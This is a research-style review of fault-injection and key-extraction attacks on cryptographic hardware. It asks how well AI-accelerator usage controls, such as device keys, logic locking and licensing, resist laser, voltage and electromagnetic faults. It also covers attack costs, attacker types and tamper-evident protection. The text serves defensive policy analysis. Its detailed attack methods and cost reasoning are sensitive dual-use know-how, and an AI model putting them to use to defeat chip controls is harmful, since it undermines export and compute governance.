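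The amount of redundancy also matters. *Beware of Insufficient Redundancy* (2022) reports tests of circuits with error-detecting codes. One version released faulty outputs in 0.02% to 0.09% of attempts, which was enough for differential fault analysis. A version with more redundancy released none. But a stronger code still releases correct results, and statistical ineffective-fault analysis uses those. Dobraunig and colleagues also defeated designs that replace a faulty ciphertext with useless data.

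Experiments have shown that the statistical attack succeeds against typical designs that combine random shares with error detection, more or less regardless of how many shares they use. A designer therefore has to build in protection against this attack specifically. For some years before these experiments, researchers generally believed that the combination would stop attacks from single ineffective faults. Clavier had pointed out that if a chip masks a value with random bits, finding a physical zero no longer reveals the real value.

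Fresh session keys help in a more limited way. The statistical attack collects results from many runs under one key, so changing the key often should keep it from collecting enough. But an attack that needs only one or two faulty results may finish before the key changes. The session must also be authenticated, usually with a long-term key. Boneh and colleagues give the example of a web server whose miscalculation during key exchange exposes its private key. A regulator that wants to recognise the same accelerator next month also needs a key that stays the same.

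Dobraunig and colleagues think a chip that reliably counted faults and then disabled itself would be well protected, including against ineffective faults of Clavier's type. They consider such a counter hard to build, because false alarms could disable a healthy chip and an attacker might stop the chip from saving the count. Most small devices lack the hardware for it. An accelerator costs far more than a smart card, so a secure counter would be easier to justify.

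### Post-quantum signatures

Signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers are starting to replace RSA and ECDSA, and researchers are actively studying how well the new schemes resist faults. The main US standard is ML-DSA, formerly called Dilithium. As *Zirah* (2026) explains, the standard allows a deterministic version, which always gives the same signature for the same message, and a hedged version, which mixes in fresh randomness. According to PQShield's *Hedged Dilithium Dis-Faulting*, the hedged version became the default to resist physical attacks, after differential fault attacks had proved devastating for the deterministic one. In some implementations of the deterministic version, a single faulty signature lets an attacker recover the secret needed to forge signatures.

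Hedging has proved less protective than its designers hoped. Jendral, Mattsson and Dubrova (2024) attacked the hedged version in *A Single-Trace Fault Injection Attack on Hedged Module Lattice Digital Signature Algorithm*. PQShield describes another attack, which researchers summarise as "fault, then correct". The attacker causes one fault during signing, then uses the public verification procedure to find how to repair the invalid signature. A successful repair reveals something about a secret value inside the calculation, and enough repairs reveal part of the key. According to eShard's *Hardware Security*, shuffling the steps of the calculation into random order only moderately increases the number of signatures required.

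The repair method starts from an invalid signature that has left the chip, so verifying each signature and withholding the invalid ones should stop it. This old precaution looks more useful here than randomness alone.

Newer signature schemes can also be vulnerable to faults. Banda, Brinkmann and Krämer (2025) examined Mirath, MQOM, PERK, RYDE and SDitH, five candidates for additional US standards. In each, the signer simulates a calculation shared among several parties and reveals part of it to prove knowledge of the key. All five were vulnerable to key recovery, forgery or both, and either attack needs only one successful fault. Banda and colleagues confirmed on a test board that the attacks were practical.

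Some fault attacks let an attacker forge signatures without first recovering the secret key. *SLasH-DSA* (2025) broke SLH-DSA, another post-quantum standard, with Rowhammer, in which software flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The paper distinguishes key recovery from universal forgery, where the attacker can sign any message, and notes that key-recovery methods do not easily turn into methods for universal forgery. A test that checked only whether a chip's key had leaked could miss such an attack.

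### When designers lock the cipher

In *Locking-Enabled Security Analysis of Cryptographic Circuits* (2024), Upadhyaya, Gay and Polian of the University of Stuttgart applied logic locking to several ciphers, so that each circuit contained both kinds of key. They assumed an attacker who legitimately has the correct locking key, can also enter wrong ones, and wants the cipher's own key, which never leaves the chip. A wrong locking key turns the cipher into a slightly different function that still uses the real cipher key but was not designed to be secure.

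Upadhyaya and colleagues simulated faults in software and gave the results to a SAT solver. With three faults, the solver never found the key of an unlocked version of PRESENT, a small cipher for simple devices. With a wrong locking key in a locked version, it succeeded in 55% of 20 runs. In a second set of tests, they used only wrong locking keys, without faults, and recovered the cipher key in 27% to 87% of attempts on three small ciphers. For one of these, LED, choosing wrong keys that disturb a late round raised the success rate from about a quarter to 100%.

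Full-size AES resisted the fault-free attack when the locking keys were random and the placement of the lock was fixed. The attack succeeded with other placements, where many bits of the cipher key fed directly into the locking block. In one version of LED, that block had 67 gates, compared with 26,104 in the cipher. The block gave key bits a short route to the output that avoided most of the cipher's rounds. In effect, the lock made the cipher key act like a locking key, with little diffusion.

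*Secure cryptographic hardware* recommends keeping the cipher key out of the locking block, and this explanation supports that remedy. The change cut the fault-free attack's success rate to nearly zero in most cases, but the attack still recovered PRESENT's key in five of 30 attempts under one configuration. Upadhyaya and colleagues also advise against placing key gates in a cipher's last three or four rounds, where fault attacks are most effective.

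In power measurements on an FPGA, they also found that two locked versions of AES leaked significantly more information than the unlocked one, though a statistical leak does not by itself yield the key. None of the circuits had defences against faults or power analysis, so the results may overstate the danger for a well-protected chip. Even so, they are a strong reason not to lock the cryptographic part of a usage control for extra security.

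### Signing keys, symmetric keys and verification keys

The principle behind the attack also applies to a device key that signs reports, but the evidence comes from older research on signatures, not from AFIA. Diffusion and complicated mathematics don't protect a signing key once the chip releases faulty signatures. The danger depends on the signature scheme and how the chip implements it. Verifying every signature before release, as OpenTitan's library does for ECDSA, blocks the simplest attacks and is safer than relying on randomness alone.

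Symmetric keys, which both parties hold, are the nearest equivalent to locking keys. If an attacker can force single bits of such a key and see whether the ciphertext changes, a standard cipher reveals the key more readily than a lock does. Shares and error-detecting codes make this harder, but the statistical attacks show that a chip with both can still leak. A control that uses its shared key only to accept or reject a licence, like one of Petrie's proposed blocks, releases no ciphertext. The published attacks that analyse ciphertexts therefore don't apply to it directly, and its security would need separate study.

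A public verification key contains no secret for fault analysis to recover, so the risk is still that an attacker alters the key or disrupts the check.

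## Whether faults can be placed precisely enough on a modern accelerator

AFIA requires an attacker to force chosen key bits to chosen values, leave the target bit alone, and hold those values while a test runs. Zhong and colleagues found in simulations that a 128-bit key can take thousands of these faults. The chip has to keep working after each one.

The laser experiments on logic locking used an FPGA made on a 28-nanometre process. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer matches the size of any particular part, but a smaller number still means smaller transistors. According to Petrie, AI accelerators are made on processes below 7 nanometres. The FPGA results carry over only if an attacker can still target single registers among much smaller and more crowded cells.

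AFIA also needs faults that force a bit to a fixed value. *Laser Fault Injection at the CMOS 28 nm Technology Node* (Dutertre, Beroulle and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these from faults that flip a bit to its opposite. A storage cell has some spots where light can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and others where it can turn a 1 into a 0. Light that affects only one kind of spot forces a value, but light that affects both flips whatever the cell holds. With smaller cells, the light may therefore flip the bit that the attacker wants to force, as well as reach neighbouring bits.

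### Methods of injecting faults

Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, compared the cheapest published ways of causing each type of fault. The main methods differ greatly in precision:

| Method | What it disturbs | Access needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | everything on the supply line | the chip's power supply | tens of dollars |
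| Clock signal | everything that runs on that clock | a clock that comes from outside the chip | about a hundred dollars |
| Electromagnetic pulse | a region of the chip | the surface of the package, which can stay closed | thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Laser | single cells, at least on older processes | bare silicon, usually from the back | usually tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars |
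| Focused X-ray beam | a single transistor | the package can stay closed | millions of dollars |
| Software (Rowhammer) | memory cells next to those the software accesses | permission to run code | an ordinary computer |

Only lasers and X-ray beams come close to the precision AFIA requires. A voltage disturbance can't select 11 registers out of 128, and an electromagnetic pulse would probably affect many registers at once on a modern chip. Rowhammer acts on main memory, but a root of trust keeps its device key in its own fuses and registers.

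Some lasers are cheap, but they don't necessarily give an attacker control over the fault. Liu and colleagues describe early experiments in which a second-hand flashgun and a laser pointer, costing $38 together, caused random faults. With careful tuning, researchers have been able to set a register to 0 or 1 at will on some chips. Breier and Hou mention a laser set-up for under $500, but estimate that a typical one costs around $100,000.

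### Laser results by manufacturing process

In 2002, researchers used a laser to change a single transistor in a microcontroller built on a 1.2-micrometre (1,200-nanometre) process. Petryk, Kabin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal Side-Channel Analysis Attack against Elliptic Curve Scalar Multiplication Accelerator*, point out that the laser spot was about as wide as the features on that chip. Transistors are now much smaller, but diffraction keeps the spot at around one micrometre. *Large Laser Spots and Fault Sensitivity Analysis* (2016) reports that some researchers suspected targeting individual transistors might become impossible at about 45 nanometres.

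Dutertre and colleagues showed that single-bit faults were still possible at 28 nanometres. They built a test chip with a block of 64 flip-flops, the storage cells that make up registers, and scanned a laser across it. With the narrowest spot, 136 positions produced a fault. One bit changed at 96 of them (about 70%), and two bits changed at the other 40. Doubling the energy raised the number of positions to 215 but hardly affected the share of single-bit faults. With a spot five times as wide, some pulses changed up to eight bits, but even at the highest energy nearly 30% of faults changed only one.

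These percentages are shares of the positions scanned, not an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who had already mapped the chip could choose the better positions. The layout of a key register also matters. When Dutertre and colleagues tested flip-flops arranged in a single row, every fault changed only one bit. AFIA needs faults that force a bit to a value, and most faults did this, while very few flipped a bit.

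The flip-flops were not computing anything during this test, so the result is less relevant to a busy circuit. They may still be a fair comparison for a key register, which also holds a constant value. Dutertre and colleagues also caused faults confined to single bytes in a working AES circuit on the same chip.

For newer processes, much of the evidence comes from engineers who use lasers to imitate the effects of radiation. *Towards a Laser to Beam SEE/SEL Estimation Methodology* (Ascázubi, 2024) describes how Intel used a laser to change the contents of most cells in a 10-nanometre memory array. The laser scanned across the array, and Ascázubi doesn't report how many bits each pulse changed. The cells needed similar amounts of energy to change, which suggests a laser setting that works on one cell may work on others.

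*Exploration of the Single Event Effect Sensitivity of a 16nm FinFET System-on-Chip* (Fongral, 2024) reports laser tests for changed bits, temporary disturbances and latch-up, a kind of internal short circuit. *Single-Event Effects Laser Testing of a 7nm FinFET System-on-Chip* (Achaq, Pouget and colleagues, 2024) describes laser tests through the back of a more advanced commercial chip that can also accelerate AI. Its abstract gives no figures for individual bits.

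| Process | Target | Published laser result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 micrometres | microcontroller | control of a single transistor | Petryk and colleagues |
| 350 nanometres | 8-bit microcontroller | single-bit or single-byte faults | Liu and colleagues |
| 90 and 45 nanometres | chips from both processes | single-bit faults, with limitations at 45 | Liu and colleagues |
| 28 nanometres | test chip | one bit changed in about 70% of faults | Dutertre and colleagues |
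| 28 nanometres | FPGA with locked circuits | whole keys recovered, no success rate given | Jain and colleagues |
| 16 nanometres | system-on-chip | changed bits, passing disturbances, latch-up | Fongral |
| 10 nanometres | memory array | most cells changed during a scan | Ascázubi |
| 7 nanometres | system-on-chip with AI acceleration | faults studied, no bit-level figures in the abstract | Achaq and colleagues |

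The most advanced process with a published count of single-bit laser faults appears to be 28 nanometres. Lasers clearly still disturb newer chips, but nobody seems to have published evidence that an attacker could force one chosen register on such a chip without affecting its neighbours.

### Why smaller cells are harder to control

Petryk and colleagues expect precise single-bit faults to become infeasible as cells shrink. One reason is that the laser spot has a fixed size, so halving the sides of a cell puts four times as many cells under the light. The other is that smaller cells run on less power, so the range between too little light to cause a fault and enough to cause permanent damage may become too narrow to use.

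This is a prediction that their experiment doesn't test, because they used a chip from a 250-nanometre process and did not try to inject faults. They think attackers will instead shine lasers on a circuit to increase its power consumption, so that power measurements reveal more of the key. So far this hasn't helped much. Their best attack recovered 91% of the key bits without the laser, and between 89% and 92% with it.

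Using a stronger pulse doesn't solve the problem either. Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* that it can disturb several parts of a circuit at once or cause latch-up, after which the chip may stop responding.

Advanced chips also use FinFETs, transistors built around a thin upright fin of silicon. Engineers sometimes burn out a single memory cell on purpose to check that they have matched its address to the right place on the chip. *Finfet SRAM Bitmap Validation Using Near Infrared Laser-Induced Damage* (2016) reports that doing this precisely is harder with FinFETs, partly because the damage isn't visible. It also describes improved equipment and a modified method, so the difficulty may not be permanent.

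An attacker may not need single-bit precision. *Large Laser Spots and Fault Sensitivity Analysis* argues that the important question is whether coarser laser faults are still useful. Coarser faults are often useful against device keys. The classic attack on RSA signatures works with any error in the affected half of the calculation, and statistical attacks on ciphers only need some internal values to be more vulnerable than others. A finer manufacturing process therefore protects better against AFIA than against the older attacks on cryptography.

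### Packaging, die size and power

In most accelerators, the processor's die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) lies face down, next to stacks of memory. Laser attacks normally go through the back of the die because metal wiring blocks light from the front. The back faces the cooler, so an attacker can reach it by removing the cooler and any lid.

Preparing the chip is still risky. Breier and Hou note that opening a package can damage the circuit or its connections, and that the attacker may have to thin the silicon with expensive machinery. They consider this the main drawback of optical methods. Owners of many accelerators could accept ruining some, but they would need at least one to survive with the key intact.

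Stacking offers more protection where one die covers another. Petrie suggests placing some of the off-switch's security blocks in parts that are hard to reach, such as the logic layer inside a memory stack, where light would have to get past other silicon and wiring. Petrie doesn't report testing this, and it would not protect a root of trust in the main processor.

A large die makes it harder to find the target. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, about 600 times the logic area of the microcontroller that Plin attacked:

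814 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 594

But this overstates the difficulty if the attacker can identify the security processor. A root of trust the size of Caliptra would be a very small part of the die. Keeping the secrets in one block makes them easier to shield, but gives the attacker a single area to find.

An accelerator that draws hundreds of watts needs its cooler, which covers the surface that a laser has to reach. The accelerator's many active circuits also produce background light and heat that can hide a faint signal from a register. Even on a small microcontroller, Plin needed about 11 hours of images for each of five comparisons. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much worse this would be on an accelerator.

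### Tools that help the attacker

Chip makers need instruments that can find defects in their own products even as transistors shrink, and attackers can use the same kinds of equipment. By 2022, engineers at IBM were studying the effects of a laser-based diagnostic technique on 7-nanometre transistors, judging by the title of *Investigation of Thermal Laser Stimulation (TLS) Effects on 7nm FinFET Transistor Parameters* (Oarethu, Song and colleagues, 2022).

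Plin used photon-emission microscopy, which detects the faint light that transistors give off when they switch. Comparing images from different operations showed roughly where the relevant register was. The laser scan that then found the sensitive spots covered only 0.006% of the chip's logic area. Zhong and colleagues suggest the same technique for finding a locked circuit. Without this technique, the size of a modern die would be a much greater obstacle.

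Some diagnostic tools can read a key without causing a fault. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* describes recovering a 256-bit AES key from the key memory of a modern FPGA. Neither this technique nor the optical probing of locking keys by Rahman and colleagues requires the attacker to force any bits, which is the hardest part of AFIA. Better diagnostic tools therefore threaten stored secrets even if precise faults become impossible.

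### Petrie's claim about circuit editing

Petrie argues that accelerators have an advantage against attackers who try to rewire them. A focused ion beam can cut and add connections on a finished chip, but Petrie says that features on processes below 7 nanometres are too small for "most common" editing tools, such as gallium beams, to resolve.

The wording doesn't rule out less common tools, and Petrie reports no attempt to edit such a chip. Comparing a process's name with a tool's resolution is also a poor test, because the name isn't a measurement of the wires an attacker would have to cut. Petrie's most ambitious threat model includes governments, the attackers most likely to have unusual equipment. For example, Breier and Hou describe X-ray beams that cost millions of dollars. They consider such methods impractical for ordinary attackers but relevant to military systems.

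Even if Petrie is right about editing, the argument doesn't apply to injected faults, because a tool can disturb a cell that it can't resolve. Intel's laser changed bits in a 10-nanometre array, although a laser spot is around 100 times wider than 10 nanometres. Limited resolution does make it harder to disturb one cell without disturbing others.

There is also a stronger argument for the off-switch than the one about resolution. An attacker would need to make thousands of accurate edits on every chip, and Petrie would place the security circuits so close to the logic they control that a mistake could ruin both. This argument doesn't apply to a design with a single root of trust, where a few edits might be enough.

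### Faults on shipped security chips

Attacks on commercial products show that faults can defeat chips built to keep secrets. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues disturbed the supply voltage of the AMD secure processor, a protected part of AMD's server chips, and ran their own code on it. They could then extract keys that vouch for the chip's attestations, and use them to fake attestation reports. Breier and Hou say that the equipment included a $30 circuit board, but that such attacks require deep knowledge of the chip. This is probably the closest precedent for an attack on a usage control's device key, and it used one of the least precise methods available. (Attestation keys can also be lost without any fault in the chip: the TEE.fail attack of 2025 recovered them from Intel server processors by observing traffic to the memory.)

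Raspberry Pi challenged researchers to recover a 128-bit secret from the permanent memory of its RP2350 microcontroller. According to Plin, the successful entries published in 2025 used voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults, or imaged the memory directly. The company responded with a revised chip, the A4, with stronger start-up code and changes to the memory.

Plin then attacked the A4 with a laser, using a set-up worth about $250,000 on a chip with its back exposed. With the chip's glitch detectors at their most sensitive setting, Plin changed the permission bits that block debugging and recovered a 128-bit test secret. The chip stores the rule against debugging in eight copies, but a single register can override it while the chip runs. Plin reported the attack to Raspberry Pi in July 2026 and concluded that firmware could not fully prevent it and that the register itself would need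 redundancy.

Microchip's secure memory chips have a similar history. An early attack extracted a secret from the ATECC508A. Hériveaux (2021), in *Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, then bypassed a security check on its successor, the ATECC608A, even though the chip checked twice. Microchip released a revision with new countermeasures in the built-in software but the same silicon, and Hériveaux (2022), in *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*, found three more vulnerabilities in it.

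In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser faults to exploit a vulnerability in an Analog Devices authentication chip. A maker of hardware wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys, had recently adopted the chip as a second layer of protection.

The most advanced product in this record is the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 4-nanometre process. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) reports that electromagnetic pulses gave researchers complete control of the chip. They had to open the phone, but not the chip's package. They could make about one attempt a second, and 0.1% to 1% of attempts succeeded, so success took 100 to 1,000 seconds on average. MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip, and that products with higher security needs should have suitable countermeasures.

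Much of this evidence comes from Ledger, which sells hardware wallets and so has a commercial interest in showing that phones are a bad place to store keys. Plin was an intern there, and Hériveaux and Abdellatif worked in its laboratory. The results are detailed, however, and the manufacturers' responses lend them support.

### Skipping a check and recovering a key bit

Most of these attacks make the chip skip a check, get the wrong result from it, or grant a permission. The chip then reveals the secret or runs code that can read it, so the attacker gets the whole key at once. AFIA instead uses faults to work out the key one bit at a time. The success of such an attack is therefore only weak evidence that AFIA would work on the same chip.

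An attacker who wants to skip a check needs only one success and usually knows when it happens. Ledger's researchers weren't even aiming for the fault that gave them a copy of the phone's start-up program. AFIA needs several forced values in place together, and the attacker can't read the key registers to see whether each fault worked. Suppose that every fault succeeds 1% of the time, the top of Ledger's range, and that a test needs 11 of them:

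0.01¹¹ = 10⁻²²

If the attacker could check each fault and repeat it until it worked, the same test would take about 1,100 attempts on average. The figure shows how much the attack depends on reliability when there is no feedback. It isn't an estimate for AFIA, because lasers can be far more reliable than this.

Plin's attack on the RP2350 falls between the two approaches. The laser forced chosen bits to 1 and they stayed there until a reset, much as AFIA requires. But Plin could check the chip's debug status after every pulse, and the attack needed to change only two bits. Clearing bits was much less selective, because pulses worked over a far wider area and often cleared the whole register. Plin had mapped the sensitive spots on the chip used in the final attack, so the experiment doesn't show how well a map made on one chip would work on another.

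A fault attack can defeat a usage control by recovering its secret or by skipping its check. The firmware licence Petrie proposed has one check per chip and holds no secret, so AFIA has nothing to recover, but a fault that skips the check could defeat it. A control that relies on a device key has to protect both the key and the code that controls access to it.

### Evidence on AI accelerators

No published work appears to show stuck-at key recovery on an AI accelerator. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) shows that physical faults can corrupt data on Nvidia's edge AI chips, but it does not list key recovery among its results.

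The lack of a demonstration isn't strong evidence that accelerators are safe, because they are expensive, their security circuits are poorly documented, and until recently few people had a reason to attack a key inside one. The MediaTek result makes it likely that coarse faults can disturb an accelerator, since TSMC makes both that chip and the H100 on closely related processes. AFIA is much less certain to work, because it would have to force values in individual registers, and the last published count of single-bit faults was for a process several generations older. A manufacturer could test this directly by giving an independent laboratory some of its chips and the layout of their key registers.

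## What one recovered key is worth to an attacker

If an attacker recovers the key from one accelerator, by fault injection or any other method, the damage to the usage control depends on how many other chips the same key would unlock.

Every copy of a locked chip has the same gates, so the same key bits make every copy work. EPIC also gives each chip its own activation key, but the bits that drive the key gates are the same on every chip. An attacker who recovers those bits from one activated chip has the locking secret for the whole product line. Research on logic locking can therefore reasonably treat one recovered key as a complete success.

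Device keys normally differ from chip to chip. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe for signed usage reports, each chip generates its own key pair and releases only the public key. An attacker who extracts one private key learns nothing about any other chip's key and has to repeat the extraction for each chip.

A control that gives each device its own key can still depend on a shared secret. Caliptra, for example, encrypts its seeds with a key that is the same in every chip of a class. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a subtler case, in which a protective enclosure could derive a unique key from its own electrical properties and use it to decrypt the firmware that the accelerator needs. Opening the enclosure would destroy the key and prevent the chip from starting. But the firmware may be the same for every chip, so an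 attacker with one unencrypted copy could use it on all of them. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

### Limiting the damage from one device key

An attacker with one device key can impersonate one chip in signed reports or location checks. To hide 10,000 chips this way, they need 10,000 keys.

Separate keys protect limits on cluster size much less than they protect location checks, because compromising a few chips may be enough to get around the limits. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attacker who splits a training run between several clusters, each within the permitted size. The clusters work mostly separately and exchange averaged updates to the model. A few compromised chips could carry these updates between clusters, so the attacker would not need to compromise the rest.

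A regulator who learns that a key has leaked can revoke it and reject anything it signs from then on. Leaks are hard to detect, however, because a copied key produces valid signatures. The regulator can look for signs of duplication, such as one key being used in two distant places or to report more work than one chip could do. This fails if only one copy is ever used to answer. The owner of a smuggled chip could keep it silent while a stand-in with the copied key replied to the regulator from a permitted country. An inspector who counted the chips on site might still notice that one was missing.

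Revocation also has little effect if the control only reports, because the chip keeps computing after the regulator stops trusting its reports. With licensing, the regulator can refuse the next renewal, which in Petrie's firmware example would stop the chip after at most six days of running. Each licence names one chip, so a licence obtained with a stolen identity would not work on others.

Short licences reduce the time an attacker can use a compromised chip, but they make honest owners more dependent on the regulator. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) adds that regular renewal could force owners to install security updates. Updates would help against a flaw in the firmware, but probably not against one in the circuit.

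Revocation and duplicate detection work badly for a shared key. Revoking it would cut off every honest owner, and duplicates would not look suspicious because thousands of chips use the key legitimately.

### A hypothetical attack budget

An invented example shows how much separate keys can matter. Suppose that an attacker spends $5 million on developing a method and then $20,000 on each extraction, and wants to free 10,000 chips from their usage control. With separate keys, the cost is

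$5,000,000 + 10,000 × $20,000 = $205,000,000

With one shared key, a single extraction is enough:

$5,000,000 + $20,000 = $5,020,000

Nobody seems to have published the real cost for an accelerator, so the $20,000 figure could be badly wrong. The next table varies that figure and compares the result with the price of the hardware, assuming $30,000 per chip, or $300 million in all.

| Cost of each extraction | Total with separate keys | Share of hardware price | Total with a shared key | Share of hardware price |
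|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $7 million | 2% | $5.0002 million | 1.7% |
| $2,000 | $25 million | 8% | $5.002 million | 1.7% |
| $20,000 | $205 million | 68% | $5.02 million | 1.7% |
| $200,000 | $2.005 billion | 668% | $5.2 million | 1.7% |

With separate keys, the attacker's total cost depends almost entirely on the cost of each extraction. Doubling the development cost to $10 million would raise the $205 million total by only 2%. With a shared key, the same change would nearly double the total, and the cost of an extraction hardly matters. Separate keys therefore protect a large stock of chips only if extraction stays expensive after the attacker has learned how to do it.

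Rahman and colleagues put the cost of finding the key registers on an older FPGA at less than $20,000. An attacker has to find them only once for each design, so repeating the extraction on identical chips could be much cheaper.

Other assumptions favour the defender. If half the chips broke during extraction, the attacker would need 20,000 attempts to end up with 10,000 working chips. At $20,000 each, the attempts would cost $400 million. The 10,000 ruined chips would cost another $300 million, bringing the total with development to $705 million. If all the chips shared one key, the attacker could afford to ruin dozens of them to recover it.

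If each extraction occupied a laboratory bench for a day, one bench would take about 27 years to get through 10,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator lasts around three years. To finish within that period, an attacker would need nine or ten benches running every day, and many of the chips would be nearly obsolete by the time the attacker unlocked them.

The price of the hardware is also an imperfect measure of what a key is worth. An attacker who can buy uncontrolled chips for $30,000 has no reason to spend more than $29,500 on each extraction, because the rest of the attack brings the total to the price of a new chip. A buyer whom export controls shut out of the market might pay far more.

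The example also assumes that the attacker needs every key. If compromising 100 chips were enough to connect several clusters, the cost with separate keys would fall to

$5,000,000 + 100 × $20,000 = $7,000,000

which is close to the cost with a shared key.

### Who might attack the chips

Whether $205 million is a deterrent depends on who has to pay it. Three works on usage controls classify the attackers differently:

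| Work | Attacker | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | minimally adversarial: spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery | unlikely |
| CNAS | covertly adversarial: spends substantially but wants to stay hidden | plausible if it leaves no obvious trace |
| CNAS | openly adversarial: spends very heavily and does not mind discovery | likely |
| Petrie | a secret $1 billion project, not run by a state, with hardware expertise | practical, and possibly at scale |
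| Petrie | a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them | practical, with better tools and perhaps a role in making the chips |
| Ansari | companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | mostly unnecessary, because they attack firmware and software |
| Ansari | well-resourced groups other than states, in permissive countries | realistic, but only against selected chips |
| Ansari | states with semiconductor laboratories | realistic, including circuit editing, but not on thousands of chips |

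The CNAS categories, from *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers, describe how much attackers will spend and whether they fear discovery, so the entries on physical attack are inferences. CNAS has doubts about how well commercial chips resist such attacks, so physical attack probably becomes practical in the covert category.

Petrie and Ansari both expect physical attacks from well-funded groups below the level of a state. Ansari has in mind voltage disturbances and measurements of power use or emissions, for which commercial tools exist. The disagreement is about scale. Petrie wants to protect stocks of 10,000 chips or more and assumes that the $1 billion project would try to unlock chips in large numbers. That budget would cover the $205 million attack almost five times. If the project already had the chips, separate keys would put 10,000 of them out of its reach only if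 each extraction cost more than

($1,000,000,000 − $5,000,000) / 10,000 = $99,500

Ansari considers it economically implausible for anyone, even a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That depends on the cost per chip, which Ansari doesn't give. A government that badly wanted 10,000 accelerators could afford $20,000 per chip for this work, but the claim would be much stronger if the cost were $200,000.

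Petrie tries to increase the work of attacking each chip by making the attacker defeat thousands of security blocks. Ansari doubts that the blocks can be as small as Petrie proposes. A budget of 40,000 transistors looks tight once designers add glitch detectors, random masking and cryptography whose timing reveals nothing about the key. Those protections matter most in the variants that store secrets, although glitch detectors would also help the main design.

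Ansari thinks a state is more likely to do serious damage through the supply chain, by inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture. One backdoor could affect an entire production run, so a single attack could again compromise thousands of chips, even if every chip had its own key. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available defences and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips.

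### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

O'Gara and colleagues call protection tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat it. Tamper-evident protection lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but doesn't prevent it. Researchers disagree about which of these a usage control needs.

The case for the higher standard starts with O'Gara and colleagues' view that usage controls may be most useful where nobody can rely on the law, such as in an agreement between rival governments. Cheating could bring a government large military or economic gains, so it would have good reason to invest in an attack. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* likewise proposes a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips. Evidence of tampering is of little use against a state that has decided to break an agreement openly, because its chips will be running without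 the control by the time anyone reports a broken seal.

Ansari argues that this is too much to require, and that the protection should make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and other non-state groups. When a state attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which cannot physically stop a government from diverting nuclear material but keeps accounts of declared material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental samples.

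Similarly, CNAS recommends tamper-evident chips as a relatively feasible next step, sufficient where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, and full tamper-proofing for later generations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. It includes seals, special packaging and video surveillance in this category, and warns that they need to be backed by enforcement.

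Inspection works best against the large-scale tampering that worries Petrie. Suppose that an inspector examines 50 chips at random and always recognises a tampered one. If the owner has tampered with 10% of a large stock, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If the owner has tampered with only 1%, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and the inspector would have to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance. Tamper evidence is therefore a good match for location checks, where an attacker needs one key for every hidden chip. It is a poorer match for limits on cluster size, where a few compromised chips might be enough.

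Inspectors will also miss things. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken without detection, though they think it would be hard to do this to a large fraction of the chips in a data centre. Inspectors may also be looking at the wrong building. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China, where even the best seal would not have helped. Ansari acknowledges that the nuclear comparison is weak in a related way, because radiation can reveal nuclear material at a border but nothing similar reveals a chip.

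Petrie and Aarne offer the most useful way to choose between the standards. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what chips have done, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. To guarantee what chips will do, the protection must also disable the accelerator before an attacker can get past the control or extract its keys. Ansari's standard therefore suits signed reports under an agreement that admits inspectors, but not an off-switch meant to work on chips that have been stolen or seized by a government.

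Even the lower standard may be hard to meet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing tamper-evident and tamper-proof products may both be inadequate for high-stakes international use. It suggests that the parties design new protections together and keep looking for attempts to defeat them.

Some proposals rely less on any single protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would probably combine on-chip mechanisms with tamper-proof cameras and on-site inspectors. If these could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm that they stayed off. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending signed checks to a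 whole data centre, with cameras that outside parties could access.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a system that does not need a processor both sides trust. A device at the edge of the data centre would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving, and each side would use passive optical splitters to check that the device works properly. A recovered accelerator key would be of little use against this system. However, the system assumes that the monitored cables are the only way out of the building, and its designers have not yet tested it in hardware. They estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could still hide about 40 megabits a second in its ordinary AI outputs, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on guards,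 access control and inspection of the wiring, without examining the silicon closely.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

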